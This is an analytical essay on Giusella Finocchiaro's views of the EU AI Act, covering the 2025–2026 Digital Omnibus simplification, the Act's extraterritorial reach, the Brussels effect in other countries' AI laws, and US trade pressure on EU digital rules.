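After the Act became law, Finocchiaro focused less on how to design it and more on reducing the rules around it. In April 2025, Studio Legale Finocchiaro listed a piece by her whose title refers to Europe's duty to simplify, along with a HuffPost interview on the need for simpler regulation. *Italian law is moving towards simplification, especially in the health sector* (Finocchiaro, 2025) then presented Italy's AI law of September 2025 as a step in that direction.

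On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Omnibus digitale sull'IA* proposed amending the AI Act to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens. A companion proposal dealt with the GDPR and other data laws. The biggest proposed change for AI was to postpone the high-risk rules, mainly because the standards were not ready. The Commission also wanted to extend simplified quality management from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized firms, which would address much of Finocchiaro's complaint about cost.

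Business groups were in favour. In its statement *Digital Omnibus*, the European fund managers' association, EFAMA, welcomed the delay because firms needed more time to prepare. In its position paper *Digital Omnibus* (2026), Italy's main employers' federation, Confindustria, backed simplification and also asked for more legal certainty. Simplification and certainty are hard to combine, because lawmakers usually provide certainty by writing more detailed rules.

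Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in spring 2026. In June, Ferrari (2026) noted in *Digital Omnibus e AI Act* that the deal still needed formal adoption, but advised banks and insurers to plan on the agreed text and use the extra time to get their AI systems under control. Under the deal, the requirements for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products that EU safety law already covers start on 2 August 2028. So in December 2026 the first bans and the duties for general-purpose models apply, but the high-risk requirements, which are central to Finocchiaro's complaint about cost, do not.

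In *Ridurre le norme non equivale a indebolire i diritti*, a newspaper column of 28 May, Finocchiaro (2026) wrote that a great effort had produced very little. She saw adjustments, such as a new ban on "nudification" (using AI to undress people in pictures) and a new legal basis for correcting bias, but nothing substantially new. The column does not discuss the postponement, which matters more to a small provider than either of those changes.

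She says this is because people confuse simplification with deregulation. She argues that protection depends on how good and effective the rules are, so some can be removed without removing any rights, and that disorderly provisions make existing rights hard to use or even understand. She also blames her fellow lawyers for wanting a detailed rule for every case to avoid the risk of interpreting a general one. As a result, she thinks, the GDPR's accountability principle has been obscured by guidelines and codes.

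Borghi (2026), in *Verso un'austerity dei diritti digitali e non solo*, compares the omnibus packages to austerity, with cuts to digital rights. The delay also weakens protection for individuals because the Act's high-risk requirements generally don't apply to systems already on the market when the requirements start, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements for years, and each postponement allows more such programs to do the same.

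Finocchiaro is right that the number of rules is a poor measure of protection, but it can be hard to tell which rules are dispensable. For example, the Commission proposed to abolish the registration of systems that fall under Annex III but that their providers consider harmless. Registration is one more form for a provider to fill in, but the register may be the only way for a journalist or a trade union to find out that a company has exempted its own hiring software, and so to challenge the exemption. Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty.

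## Europe's wish to set global rules and the danger of isolation

Finocchiaro sees a geopolitical aim in the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. In *La regolazione dell'intelligenza artificiale*, she writes that the proposal rests on its strategic value and otherwise mostly sets administrative conditions for selling AI products. The EU wanted other parts of the world to adopt its model. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University whose 2020 book Finocchiaro cites, calls this spread of EU rules the Brussels effect. Companies may apply EU rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than several, or other states may copy EU law.

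### Three models and a contest over rules

In the Venice talk of November 2021, Finocchiaro divides the market into three areas of influence, though she admits this is a simplification. Europe regulates new technologies. The United States lets companies regulate themselves and relies on antitrust law, which limits monopolies. China practises state capitalism, in which the government directs the economy. But she adds that China was also writing more law, including a personal data law that took effect that month. Shanghai had just opened an exchange for trading data and hoped to make its rules a global reference, so Europe already had a competitor in exporting rules. The European and Chinese models also overlap, since China's personal data law borrows heavily from the GDPR.

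In its explanation of the proposal, the Commission said it wanted to preserve the EU's technological leadership. Finocchiaro answers that the EU has no such lead in AI, so it competes with the US and China in making rules instead. In a footnote, she cites a European Investment Bank report, quoted from a 2021 article by N. Serri in the journal *Aspenia*. According to the report, 80% of yearly world investment went to the US and China and only 7% to Europe.

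These figures combine AI with blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, so they are only a rough guide to AI. But later figures support her point. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the US and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom, the highest in Europe.

The Commission also said it wanted to protect the EU's "digital sovereignty" and use its regulatory powers to shape global rules. Finocchiaro thinks this sovereignty is partly about asserting the EU's own model against those of the US and China. She thinks it is also about asserting the EU's authority over its member states, so that different national laws do not split the digital market. Influence abroad has been harder to achieve than uniform rules at home, because it depends on companies and governments that the EU does not control, whereas an EU regulation applies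 directly in every member state. Italy's 2025 AI law, for example, expressly adds no duties for AI systems beyond those in the Act.

### How far the Act reaches

Article 2 of the proposal covered any provider that sold an AI system in the EU, wherever the provider was based. It also covered providers and users abroad if the system's output was used in the EU. A Chicago company that used a program on American servers to rank job applicants for a firm in Milan, then emailed the scores to Italy, would have to follow the Act even if it had never sold software in Europe. The final Act keeps both rules and extends the first to general-purpose models.

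Finocchiaro compares the AI Act's reach beyond the EU to Article 3 of the GDPR, which covers companies abroad if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The rules are similar, but the GDPR's reach depends on where the people are, while the AI Act's depends on where the product or its output goes. The Commission included output to stop companies from avoiding the law by running their systems outside the EU.

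Such rules are hard to enforce against a company with no office or assets in Europe, so the final Act requires every foreign provider of a high-risk system to appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact. The authorities can also order the system off the European market.

The Act imposes no duties on the Chicago company when it ranks Chicago applicants for a Chicago employer. A Brussels effect, which goes beyond the Act's legal reach, would begin if the company gave those applicants the same safeguards anyway, or if Illinois passed a similar law.

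### Fortresses and bridges

Finocchiaro wants Europe to have its own model, but in Venice she warned that building it alone would isolate Europe. Using what she called a well-known image, she said that if we want to build fortresses, we must also remember to build bridges to other systems. She reasons that the market for AI is global while law stops at borders, so in many cases only international rules can work.

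Finocchiaro had seen such rules made at UNCITRAL, which usually works through model laws. Governments negotiate these texts together, and each country can then adopt or adapt them. More than 80 states have legislation based on or influenced by UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce. In the 2022 article, she mentions its work on AI in contracts, which led to a model law on automated contracting in 2024.

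Governments find it much harder to agree on the subjects of the AI Act. Most want contracts concluded by software to be valid, because they all gain from trade, but not all of them want to limit facial recognition by their own police. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, did produce a treaty on AI, which the EU, the UK and the US signed in September 2024. But it consists mostly of principles and lets each country decide how to apply them to private companies. In a smaller step towards agreement with other countries, the EU brought the final Act's definition of AI close to that of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Europe in 2024 was therefore less isolated than Finocchiaro had feared, although the treaty had far less content than the Act.

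She also doubts that certifying products is enough to make Europe a world leader. In the 2022 article, she lists problems that Europe would have to solve first: who is liable for damage, how data can lawfully flow to AI systems, and how victims of discrimination can get quick and effective remedies. She thinks only the EU could take this on at that point in history. The GDPR's success abroad partly supports her view, since it gave people rights that other countries could copy. However, a government may find it easier to copy a list of risky uses than a new system of liability, so a law can spread without solving the hardest problems.

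### Do companies apply the rules worldwide?

Bradford expects companies to adopt EU rules worldwide if the EU has a large market, capable regulators and strict rules, if companies cannot escape those rules by moving, and if making a separate version for Europe is impractical. AI systems differ most on the last condition. Training a general-purpose model is so expensive that a developer will usually want to sell the same one everywhere. A separate European version of a hiring program is easier to make, because its maker can keep logs and add human review for European customers only.

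In a 2022 report on the proposal, the researchers Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tentatively concluded that parts of it would spread in both ways. They thought companies would be most likely to apply the rules worldwide where large American firms sold high-risk systems. Nobody can test this until the high-risk requirements apply.

The GDPR provides precedents for both global influence and isolation. In 2018 Microsoft extended the law's main individual rights to its customers worldwide. That year Facebook also moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones so that the GDPR would not cover them.

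The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so there is some early evidence of the Act's influence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Commission's code of practice, a set of voluntary commitments for meeting those duties, while Meta refused. If companies sell the same models everywhere, they can hardly assess and reduce the severe risks of their most capable ones for Europe alone. But several of them had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so their safety work is not entirely due to the EU.

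In 2024 Meta withheld from European customers new models that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its main dispute was over data protection, not the AI Act, but the case shows that a company can leave Europe out instead of applying European rules everywhere.

### Do other states copy the Act?

There is more evidence that states are copying the Act, though usually selectively. In a 2025 comparison of the European, American and Chinese models, Ferrari and Diana still treated the Brussels effect as a possibility.

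South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. It requires risk management, human oversight and explanations for "high-impact" AI, which covers uses such as hiring and loan decisions. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a local representative. These features resemble the EU's, but the Korean law does not ban any uses outright, and much of it is about promoting the industry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, a tiny fraction of what the AI Act allows. The government also promised not to impose any fines for at least a year.

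Brazil's bill is closer to the European model, and Pietrangelo, Nannipieri and Calderonio begin their chapter on Brazilian AI legislation in *Dialoghi sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2025) with that model. The text the Senate approved in December 2024 includes banned uses, a high-risk class and impact assessments. It also gives people affected by high-risk systems the right to contest a decision and ask for human review. At the start of 2026 the bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies. Finocchiaro had complained that the EU proposal lacked new tools of this kind, so Brazil may improve on the European model in the respect she cared about most.

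Other governments have chosen differently. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties and mainly promotes AI research and use. Canada's AI bill, which would have set duties for "high-impact" systems, lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

Some American states have also borrowed European ideas. Colorado's 2024 law placed duties on developers and users of high-risk systems in areas such as employment and lending, but the legislature postponed it in 2025 before it took effect. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill. Texas began with a similar draft but passed a much narrower law, aimed mostly at intentional misuse. In September 2025, California instead required developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. This resembles the EU's treatment of models with systemic risk, but it also made mandatory what some Californian companies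 were already doing.

### The American response, from 2023 to 2026

In their column of 19 September 2023, Finocchiaro and Pollicino expected the main competition to come from new American law. US senators had proposed a bipartisan plan for an independent federal agency to oversee AI. The plan would also have denied AI companies the legal immunity that internet services have for what their users post.

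The column gives three reasons for American lawmakers' sudden hurry. They did not want to live with European rules again, as they had after the GDPR, and hoped to promote an alternative before the EU finished the AI Act. Federal lawmakers also wanted to act before the states, above all California, which had already adopted the parts of the GDPR it liked. And they feared deepfakes and foreign disinformation in the 2024 presidential election. Finocchiaro and Pollicino warned that each continent or region might have its own rules, and they wanted Europe and America at least to find a common language.

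They were right about the states but not about Congress, which did not pass the plan. President Trump's government then turned against much of the regulation that the senators had wanted. State laws differed, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a unified approach that would favour innovation, as Linklaters' *White House's AI Action Plan* explains. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order he criticised Colorado's law by name, so federal opposition now also threatens the state laws that most resemble the European one.

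The US government also pressured the EU directly. Eunews reported that in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. That November, according to Euronews (2025), the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked relief from the 50% tariffs on European steel and aluminium to a more "balanced" application of the EU's digital rules.

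Most of this pressure concerned the EU's laws on online platforms and digital markets, not the AI Act. Gizmodo's *The U.S. and EU Are Fighting Over Who Controls Big Tech* treats a 30% tariff announced in July 2025 as retaliation for digital rules because it came just after the code of practice for AI. The timing is weak evidence because Trump was threatening many trading partners with tariffs that month.

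The pressure did affect how the EU enforced its other laws. *L’inverno della sovranità digitale europea* recounts how the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, held up a competition fine against Google because Trump had not yet signed an order cutting tariffs on European cars. The Commission imposed the fine on 5 September 2025, but at €2.9 billion it was well below what it generally sets in similar cases.

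Four days later, Studio Legale Finocchiaro posted a HuffPost interview with Finocchiaro. According to its headline, Trump is defending American big tech against the EU, which makes everything negotiable, even the rules. In Venice, she feared that Europe would build a model without the others. The danger here is different, because a government that trades its rules for lower tariffs may not have a firm model at all.

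Aspen Institute's *I rapporti transatlantici nel quadro globale* (2026) helps explain why the EU is vulnerable. In the conflict between the US and China, control of chokepoints in global supply chains mattered most, not economic size. The Brussels effect, by contrast, relies on a large market, and Europe depends on American chips and cloud services to run much of its AI. EUISS's *Reining in the US ‘tech-industrial complex’* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that the American government has shown little willingness to defend technology companies in their disputes with national authorities, which gives the EU a chance to stand its ground.

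Finocchiaro's firm posted the interview on the same day as her column on how the US and China differ in their strategies for leadership. Both governments had published AI plans that July. According to PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*, the American plan aims to remove "onerous regulation" and control exports of AI chips, while the Chinese plan promotes open-source software and cooperation with developing countries. In *Winning the AI Race?*, Hine and Floridi (2025) argue that the American plan continues an existing strategy of AI leadership.

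Finocchiaro's three models of 2021 only partly fit these plans. The US still prefers to let AI companies regulate themselves, but its government now intervenes heavily through export controls and tariffs. China still directs its economy, but it also offers other countries the kind of cooperation that she urged on Europe.

By then, others also saw the EU changing course. MediaLaws' *AI Made in Europe?* describes a shift from the Brussels effect to industrial policy, in which Europe would try to build more AI as well as regulate it. This shift addresses the weakness Finocchiaro had pointed out with her investment figures.

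Two later titles suggest she had become more worried about Europe's ability to act. A December 2025 post says Europe needs strategy and vision when it legislates. In March 2026 her firm announced a talk on Rai Radio 1, Italy's main public radio station, titled "Europa, l'arbitro senza fischietto" ("Europe, the referee without a whistle"). The rest of the title says AI is racing ahead while the rules struggle to keep up, a complaint she had already made about the proposal in 2021.
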